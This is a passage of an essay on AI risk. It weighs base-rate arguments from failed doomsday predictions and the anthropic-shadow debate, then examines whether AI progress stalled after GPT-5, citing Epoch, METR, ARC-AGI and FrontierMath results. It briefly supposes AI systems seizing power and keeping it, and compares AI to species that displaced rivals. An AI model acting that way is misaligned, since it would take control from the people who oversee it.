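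The rule works as if we had seen one success and one failure before we started counting. The real record contains no successes, so the whole 0.5% comes from the imaginary one and is not a measured risk. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of success stays the same, and neither is true here. Many of the dates come from the same few passages of the Bible, so their failures partly repeat one another. If the 200 predictions amounted to only 20 independent ones, the rule would give 1/22, or 4.5%.

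### Which predictions should we count?

Ryan Briggs made a version of the argument in a forum post, *the ai messiah*. In the comments, he described his reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one) as claims that a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly and perish if we don't. One commenter replied that other classes fit just as well. A physicist warning of atomic weapons in 1942 would have sounded outlandish, as would a doctor who wanted to lock down a province in January 2020. An Aztec ruler in 1519 had good reason to distrust his priests' prophecies, but the Spanish who had landed on the coast did destroy his empire. None of these events ended humanity, but they show that sudden upheavals happen.

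A sceptic might prefer to count only secular warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, lists eight ways in which large numbers of people since the First World War have expected civilisation to end: ever deadlier weapons, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He mentions five more that never caught on with the public, including self-replicating nanotechnology and accidents at particle accelerators.

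People who fear AI sometimes choose a different reference class, species displaced by more capable ones. *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small people of Flores, and all three are gone. Another possible class is warnings from people who worked on the technology themselves. In four well-known cases, Edward Teller worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Leo Szilard warned of a nuclear arms race, Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and molecular biologists feared in the 1970s that gene-splicing might create dangerous organisms. Szilard and Fleming were right, while the other two disasters have not happened.

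Laplace's rule gives these answers:

| Reference class | Cases | "Successes" | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Popular secular warnings listed by Palladium | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| The same, with the five obscure ones | 13 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Other human species that met *Homo sapiens* and disappeared | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| The same, with chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, which survive | 7 | 3 | 44% |
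| Builders' warnings, if only human extinction counts | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Builders' warnings, if serious harm of the predicted kind counts | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The secular warnings look more relevant to AI than the religious ones, and the probability estimated from them is 20 times higher, but only because there are fewer of them. Eight failures are weaker evidence than 200, so the estimate depends more on Laplace's starting assumption. Counting all eight as failures also favours the sceptic. Forecasts about nuclear war describe what would happen if one broke out, and none has since 1945, so they remain untested. Global warming is still under way. Forecasts on these two subjects make up four of the eight, and excluding them raises the estimate to 17%.

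The species figures are no better. Nobody knows how much our ancestors contributed to the disappearance of the other human species, and those species did not design their successors. Anyone with a different four builders in mind could make the same complaint about my choice.

We can also count past disasters instead of failed predictions. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is a rate of about 2% a year. All were epidemics, wars or famines. None of the many technologies developed in that time has caused a catastrophe on this definition, so the arrival of a new one shouldn't by itself raise our estimate much above the base rate. This is better evidence for the sceptic than the failed predictions are, because it concerns how often catastrophes happen rather than how well people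 predict them. But the worry about AI is that it can act for itself, unlike earlier technologies, and we can't learn from their record how much that difference matters.

The commenter who brought up the Aztecs called this sort of exchange "base-rate tennis" and thought it should shift opinions much less than learning the details would. That seems right, because the answers in the table run from 0.5% to 80%, and choosing between them requires the kind of argument about what AI is like that using a base rate was meant to avoid.

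### Ehrlich's famine and the ozone layer

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He had some grounds for alarm. The world's population was about 3.5 billion and on course to double in roughly 35 years, and India had depended on American grain after the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. Ehrlich endorsed a proposal to stop sending food to countries that its proponents considered beyond saving, including India.

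Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely thanks to short, high-yielding varieties descended from those Norman Borlaug's team had bred in Mexico. The world now feeds more than eight billion people. According to an opinion piece on the website Human Progress, Ehrlich still said at 90 that only his dates were wrong. The piece quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter, asking how many years the world must go without ending before a forecaster concludes that his reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

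Six years after Ehrlich's book, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they must drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

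Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) disputed the theory that these chemicals destroy ozone, and estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% by 1984. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in Antarctica was falling by about a third every spring. Nobody had predicted this hole, which formed because reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles released chlorine far faster than in scientists' models. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out nearly all production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

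I think a careful reader in 1975 had a fair chance of telling these two warnings apart. Other people could test each part of Molina and Rowland's mechanism separately. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air far from any factory. Ehrlich's argument depended on harvests failing to keep up with population, and by 1968 there was evidence against that. India had just brought in a record wheat crop, and an American aid official had coined the phrase "green revolution" two months before Ehrlich's book came out. Molina and Rowland also said what would happen if production continued, whereas Ehrlich said that famine would come whatever anybody did.

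In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that we should discount predictions of doom somewhat because people enjoy apocalyptic stories. But he also suggests judging a warning by how many experts believe it and whether they act as though they do. Ehrlich, he says, convinced few experts. The supposed scientific consensus of the 1970s on a coming ice age is a myth, since most papers on the subject in that decade predicted warming. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to say whether experts who fear AI are responding to good evidence.

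None of these tests is foolproof. Someone who checked on the ozone warning in 1984 would have found the official estimate of the damage shrinking and might reasonably have concluded that the scare was fading, a year before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The AI case falls between the two. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do, as chemists could measure CFCs in the air, and most of the warnings are conditional on development continuing. It is much harder to test in advance whether a system would seize power and keep it.

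### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Most people would count Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer as a success, although the worst of the predicted damage never happened. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that two thirds of the planet's ozone would have been lost by 2065. If they are right, anyone who judged warnings only by whether disaster followed would class Molina and Rowland as alarmists because governments listened to them and prevented the damage.

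Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, lists pollution among the apocalypses that failed to arrive and credits the normal operation of industry with solving it. But he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements. If factories install scrubbers because a law requires them, that is evidence that the warnings worked, at least in part.

Before crediting a failed prophet with preventing a disaster, though, we need some evidence about what would have happened without the warning. Ehrlich can't take credit for the wheat, because Borlaug had been breeding it since the 1940s and Ehrlich had said that no crash programme would be enough. The case of the year 2000 computer bug is less clear. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in the many small firms and some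 whole countries that did much less, which suggests that the danger had been exaggerated, even if some of the repairs were necessary.

Other warnings were partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities much as he had feared, but civilisation survived. Palladium puts the war's toll at around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War. Counting this as a failed prediction is technically correct but leaves out how much of the warning came true.

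The same problem arises with warnings about AI systems that already exist. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for most of 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it without any obvious disaster. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that safety advocates have a "crying wolf" problem because companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended. Scott Alexander answers with a story about someone taking increasing doses of an untested drug. A friend objects to each dose, but the first few do no harm, so the user decides the friend is a fraud and then dies from the next dose. A warning that a step might be dangerous isn't a failed prediction if that step turns out to be safe. Still, the friend would be more helpful if he could say roughly which dose would be lethal, and it is fair to ask him Brand's question.

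### Nobody records a correct forecast of extinction

Another objection to the count of 200 failures is that if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be around to add it to the list. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post replying to Briggs, concludes that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end of the world.

The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper on natural disasters by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), which argued that historical records understate the danger of events that could have killed all observers. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, which people survive in 50 worlds. Only 50 of the 550 worlds that still have people,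 or about 9%, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the eruption gets deadlier, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should put no confidence in estimates from the historical record.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) points out that the factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will typically find when the true chance is already known, whereas we have to infer the chance from what survivors found.

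Suppose that geologists look back over eleven such periods and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per period, the probability of getting that record and surviving is about 3.9%. If the chance is one in two, the probability is about 0.05%, because there would usually have been more eruptions and one of them would probably have wiped us out. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely under the lower chance. I calculated these figures using the paper's survival rate. Surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the danger is small, and this cancels the bias that worried Ćirković and colleagues.

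Thomas illustrates the point with an analogy. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and his dog sometimes barks when she sees heads. This time she never barks. Her silence by itself suggests that there weren't many heads, but Jacob has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it. In the volcanic case, eruptions correspond to heads and extinction to a bark. Once we have counted the eruptions, the fact that none caused extinction adds no evidence about how often they occur.

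An obvious objection is that Jacob could have heard a bark, whereas we could never have observed our own extinction. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance and could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. She instead finds exactly the record that we have, and she should draw the ordinary conclusion from it. The record supports the same conclusion for us, even though only Jill could have found something different. As Thomas expects, some philosophers will resist the step about how the number of people who ever exist should affect our reasoning, but I still find his reply convincing. If each of those 200 predictions had had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would almost certainly be extinct by now.

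Sceptics can count failed predictions of extinction, but these are not good evidence about AI. Thomas discusses an estimate based on our species' having survived for about 200,000 years. Survival for that long is a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. This is very reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but superhuman AI existed in none of those years. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, which argues the sceptical side, notes that the base rate for human extinction is zero and admits that this is only mild comfort. Landau-Taylor also accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918, so even a perfect record from safer times would be a poor guide to later ones.

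### What coffee has to do with it

Alexander attacked this style of argument in a 2024 essay. He had seen a social media thread in which someone argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and therefore AI would be fine too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he couldn't understand how intelligent people found it persuasive. He compared it to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

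A past false alarm, such as the scare over coffee, could be used in several ways to argue against expecting a catastrophe from AI. It could show that confident people can be mistaken, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain of doom, and hardly anybody is. It could be a reminder of many other false alarms, but people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so the sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Or it could be one piece of evidence among many, in which case its weight depends on how the sceptic found it. A randomly chosen scare that came to nothing would tell us a little, but one that the sceptic went looking for tells us almost nothing, since we already knew that such cases exist.

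To his credit, Alexander noticed that his own side does the same thing. People worried about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. That shows that one expert was wrong about one impossibility. (Alexander adds that the coffee story isn't even a good false alarm. Kings feared coffee houses as places where people would plot revolutions, and people did.)

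He is right that no list of failed predictions can refute an argument about AI. But readers who can't judge the argument for themselves have to decide how much weight to give the experts' alarm, and for this purpose the record of similar warnings is relevant. Suppose that experts raise the alarm in 90% of cases where a danger is real. If they also raise it in 10% of cases where it isn't, their alarm should move someone who starts at 5% up to about 32%. If the record shows that they raise it in 60% of the harmless cases, the same alarm should move that person only to about 7%. (The numbers are invented.)

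A record of failed predictions can make us doubt even an argument we can't fault. A commenter on *the ai messiah* describes people who have heard so many convincing arguments for false conclusions that they no longer take being convinced as strong evidence of truth. That is often sensible for someone without the training to find the mistake. The commenter thinks that AI safety researchers can escape this doubt because they invite criticism and reason more carefully than most millenarians. Perhaps they do, but outsiders would want to see evidence of this in the researchers' results.

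In 1974, an atmospheric chemist could judge Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs and the ozone layer by checking the reactions, without asking how many earlier prophets had been wrong. Other people had to rely on track records, and the most relevant one was that of warnings from chemists. Ehrlich's and Miller's mistakes should have counted for little. Nobody seems to have assembled the record needed to judge warnings about AI this way. That would mean taking every warning that scientific bodies issued over a fixed period, before looking at the outcomes, and then scoring each one with allowance for whatever people did in response. Until someone does this, the sceptic's 200 failed dates will mostly be evidence about people who set dates, and both sides will go on choosing their own examples.

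## The 2025 claim that AI progress had stalled

The claim that AI progress had stalled took about a year to test, while most disagreements about AI catastrophe will take decades to settle. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck users as a leap, and Sam Altman encouraged people to expect another. Before the launch he posted a still from a *Star Wars* film, and at the launch he said using GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject.

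In *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected reactions to the model's launch. Within hours, people were posting its mistakes in chess, reading and pictures of bicycles. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in about an hour. More than 4,000 people signed a petition asking for the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back. Some of the trouble came from GPT-5's design as a family of models with a "router" that decided which of them should answer each question. Altman said the day after the launch that the router had been broken for part of it, making GPT-5 look much stupider than it was.

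Marcus called GPT-5 an incremental advance, hardly better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. He concluded that "pure scaling", making the same kind of model ever larger, would not lead to AGI. He granted that there had been real progress in some respects, but complained that neural networks still failed on problems unlike those in their training data, as he had been pointing out since 1998.

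The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a more technical explanation in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published by the *New Yorker* on 12 August. He wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 made large leaps because of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. After GPT-4, bigger models and longer pre-training brought smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. In a summary on his website, Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one. He expected post-training to lead to better products but no more large leaps. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), he said that making models bigger "has stopped working across the board."

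A University of Edinburgh article on whether AI had plateaued speculated that GPT-5's "deeper reasoning" model might only be a way of querying existing models more intensively. But the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* (2025) pointed out that a disappointing product doesn't show that progress has stalled, since OpenAI had released a family of models and a router rather than a new and much larger base model.

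### What the sceptics could cite in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, for which it had polled 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

This survey result is good evidence that Marcus's view was not fringe, but it is little evidence about whether progress had slowed. Someone can expect AI to improve quickly for ten years and still think that AGI needs another idea. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, because the first models trained to reason at length before answering were about six months old, and a respondent could have counted them as more scaling or as the new idea.

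In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and checked every move. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their limit on output length. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

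Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known rebuttal, naming Anthropic's Claude as co-author. He later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. One decisive point was that six or more pairs of people can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of the river-crossing puzzle that have no solution.

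Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. At roughly ten tokens a move (a token is a word or part of one), fifteen discs need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models could write. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. He also found that models could write a short program that printed the full solution for fifteen discs. A person would prefer to write a program too, but someone who knows the procedure can follow it by hand, if slowly.

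The Apple study therefore did find that these models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure step by step without tools. But it tested them at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast they were improving. Neither does an Arizona State University study that Marcus thought was even worse news for the industry. It found that step-by-step reasoning broke down outside the training data, but it used very small models trained from scratch on artificial letter puzzles. Marcus wrote that it had shown this for the latest and greatest models, which it had not tested.

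### Per release, per year and per dollar

People who say that progress has slowed may mean that each new release improves less on the last, that AI improves less in a year than it used to, or that each improvement costs more. Often one of these is true and another is not. If a company goes from releasing a model every two years to releasing one every two months, each improvement will look small even if the yearly gain has doubled. GPT-5's users were mostly comparing it with models only months old.

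The difference between progress per year and progress per dollar follows from the scaling laws themselves. The paper that Newport's article starts from, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in January 2020, found that a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computing power used to train it, if data and model size grow in proportion:

L(C) = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the error (technically the "loss"), C is the computing power and k is a constant. The exponent is very small. Doubling the computing power cuts the error by 3.4%, and halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Suppose that developers quadruple the computing power every year:

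| Year | Computing power | Error | Fall over the year | Fall per extra unit of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.933 | 6.7% | 0.022 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.871 | 6.7% | 0.0052 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.812 | 6.7% | 0.0012 |

The error falls by the same percentage every year, so progress looks steady from year to year. Yet a unit of computing power yields about eighteen times less improvement in the third year than in the first. Diminishing returns of this kind were part of the scaling laws from the start, so finding them in 2025 does not show that the laws have failed. Altman more or less conceded the point at GPT-5's launch. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), he saw "orders of magnitude more gains" ahead, but said OpenAI would have to invest in computing power at an "eye-watering" rate to get them.

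Newport made the stronger claim that models had fallen off the curve. That is possible, but we can't tell from the formula whether it happened. The formula is about predicting text, and nobody has an equally simple law relating better text prediction to better mathematics or programming. To judge progress in those skills, we need measurements of what the models can do.

### How to measure progress over several years

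A single test is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because scores on it usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the questions are too hard, climb quickly, and flatten out once models answer most questions correctly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Anyone who followed only this test would have thought that progress had stopped.

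Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. It treats every model as having some level of general capability, and every test as having a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model's expected score on a test is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

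where c is the model's capability, d the test's difficulty and s its steepness. Take an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12% on it, a model at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Epoch works backwards from thousands of real scores to the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both.

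The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A model needs at least four test results to get a score, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new data. The index also shares the faults of the tests it uses, since developers can tune models to do well on them. Epoch tries to limit this by running many tests itself.

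METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives models tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks to find out how long they take. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

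Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this falls short of measuring ability at a job. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks out of 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model with a one-month horizon on tidy programming tasks could therefore not necessarily replace an employee for a month.

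### The pace before and after GPT-5

In the figures Epoch AI published in September 2026, the index rose from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Over those 233 days, it rose at roughly 11 points a year. Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September 2026, at 167. That is a gain of 17 points in 392 days, or roughly 16 a year. If progress had stalled in August 2025, the second rate should have been much lower than the first.

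The apparent speed-up deserves less trust than the absence of a slowdown. It depends a good deal on starting with o1, which was ahead of the trend when it came out. Starting three months earlier with o1-mini, at 136.6, gives about 15 points a year up to GPT-5, and then the pace has barely changed. Epoch's own straight line through the record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year:

| Model | Released | Index | Epoch's trend line |
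|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |

GPT-5 scored almost exactly on the trend line, but this is a weak test because Epoch fitted the line to GPT-5 and the other record-setting models up to June 2026. Astra is a fairer test because Epoch had collected its data two days before Astra launched. The line predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% chance of a score between about 162 and 171, and Astra scored slightly above the middle of that range.

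The same figures explain the disappointment with GPT-5. It was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but nearly 24 points ahead of the original GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers older models, puts GPT-4 only about 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5. On this measure, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about three times as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that had amazed many people, although the scores for the oldest models are very uncertain. Users got most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gradually, from models released in between. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the index, on average one every seven or eight weeks and each by about two points.

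Time horizons show much the same pattern. In the METR figures that Epoch reproduces, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 for o1, 137 for GPT-5 and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled about every seven months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every four months between o1 and GPT-5. The margins of error are wide, with a range for Opus 4.5 from under 2 hours to about 20. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range from 5 to 66. The longest tasks took people only about 30 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 hours or 20. In May 2026, METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. The horizons are good evidence that progress continued through GPT-5 and into early 2026, but they provide little evidence about the pace since then.

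Newport was right that pre-training alone was no longer giving the fastest progress. Epoch found that the best models without special training in reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the rate of reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as its largest model yet, scored 137.6, about five points below o1, which a smaller-scale approach had produced two months before. But Newport was wrong to expect that post-training could add only small improvements to narrow skills. Epoch's best estimate is that the overall pace changed in April 2024, rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was more than a year before people announced that progress had stopped, and it was largely due to the industry's change of method.

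Figures from the autumn of 2026 support the same conclusion. In mid-November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. He also reported scores of 62 and 65 for the two models on a separate index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, where the highest score in early September had been 53. He added that users' first reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were unpromising, as they had been to GPT-5.

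### What happened on the hardest tests

Marcus's favourite example in August 2025 was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The designers chose puzzles that ordinary people can solve but models can't answer from memory. GPT-5 scored about 10% and Grok 4 about 16%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%.

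ARC Prize, the foundation behind these puzzles, released a harder kind in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small video games without instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. At the launch, no leading model scored as much as 1%. On the foundation's standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 99.9%. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* explains that both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are genuine but come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. The higher score used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, and it is still a very large gain in six months on a test designed to expose what models lacked.

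FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about fifty research-level mathematics problems that specialists wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5, solved six of 48 (13%) in autumn 2025. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved fifteen (31%). By June, GPT-5.5 was at about 75% and Claude Fable 5 at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra.

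The figures from June onwards come from a corrected version of the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch repaired 135 problems across FrontierMath and removed twelve, together about 42% of the collection. Scores rose as a result, so some of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and impossible to score on, GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% would have been equivalent to about 53% on a sound test. Even on that extreme assumption, the models released by June scored well above 53%.

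Unlike school problems, competition problems and the problems in FrontierMath, research problems don't have known answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* overview, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, including on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resolved or made "substantial progress" on problems that had been open for decades, in fields from coding theory to high-dimensional geometry.

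That wording is broad, and a company announcing its model's results will leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a fairer test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who specialises in Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 a problem. Nobody could pick out the successes afterwards or pass off a plausible argument as a proof. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

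That result supports both sides. Proving two new theorems for $300 each would have been astonishing in August 2025, when GPT-5's critics were pointing out its mistakes in basic arithmetic. But a system that gets almost everything right on the hardest exam available and then fails on 66 of 68 open questions is still a long way from doing what mathematicians do. The announcements show that machines can sometimes produce new mathematics, and the Erdős test gives a better idea of how often.

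### Flawed and leaked tests

Sceptics often reply that the scores are inflated, and some were. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard programming test, measures whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 after an audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the published fix can pass even though it may not be able to solve the problem itself.

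The same audit also found errors that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. MMLU and the first version of FrontierMath also contained such errors. Leaks weaken the claim of rapid progress more than these errors do, because they would raise newer models' scores without any improvement in ability.

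FrontierMath offers a direct check on whether access to test problems inflates scores. OpenAI paid for the test and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%), the opposite of what we would expect if it had benefited from this access. However, the numbers are small, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

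Score inflation is also a poor explanation of the whole trend. It would have to grow by about the same amount every year and affect many different tests, including new ones such as ARC-AGI-3, whose games the developers had not seen. Some of the gain of 14 points a year may well come from developers tuning their models to the tests, but nearly all of it would have to come from that if real progress had stopped since GPT-5.

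### Reliability, understanding and cost

Most people took the claim made in August 2025 to be that AI systems had stopped getting much better or soon would, and the evidence refutes that. It does not refute Marcus's view that larger language models alone won't reach AGI. The models of 2026 combine pre-training with extensive training on reasoning, and they write and run programs as they work, so their success doesn't vindicate pure scaling. Marcus had called for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and representations, and he can fairly say that a model that uses programs for its calculations is partway there. But if every successful change of method counts as a departure from scaling, his thesis becomes very hard to test and offers little reassurance to people worried about how capable AI will be in five years.

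His complaint about reliability has held up better. A 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which for GPT-5 was only about 25 minutes, compared with more than two hours at 50%. Even an 80% success rate is low by workplace standards, since few employers would keep someone who failed one task in five. Marcus told Newport in 2025 that he didn't hear many companies saying that the year's models were much more useful than the last, and use in firms has grown less dramatically than test scores. But reliability has been improving too, with the 80% horizon also growing exponentially.

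Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and led AI research at Meta for years, makes the more basic objection that systems trained mainly to predict text will never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks most of what people know about the world comes from seeing it and acting in it. He wants systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to plan. He has also argued that a language model's errors must accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

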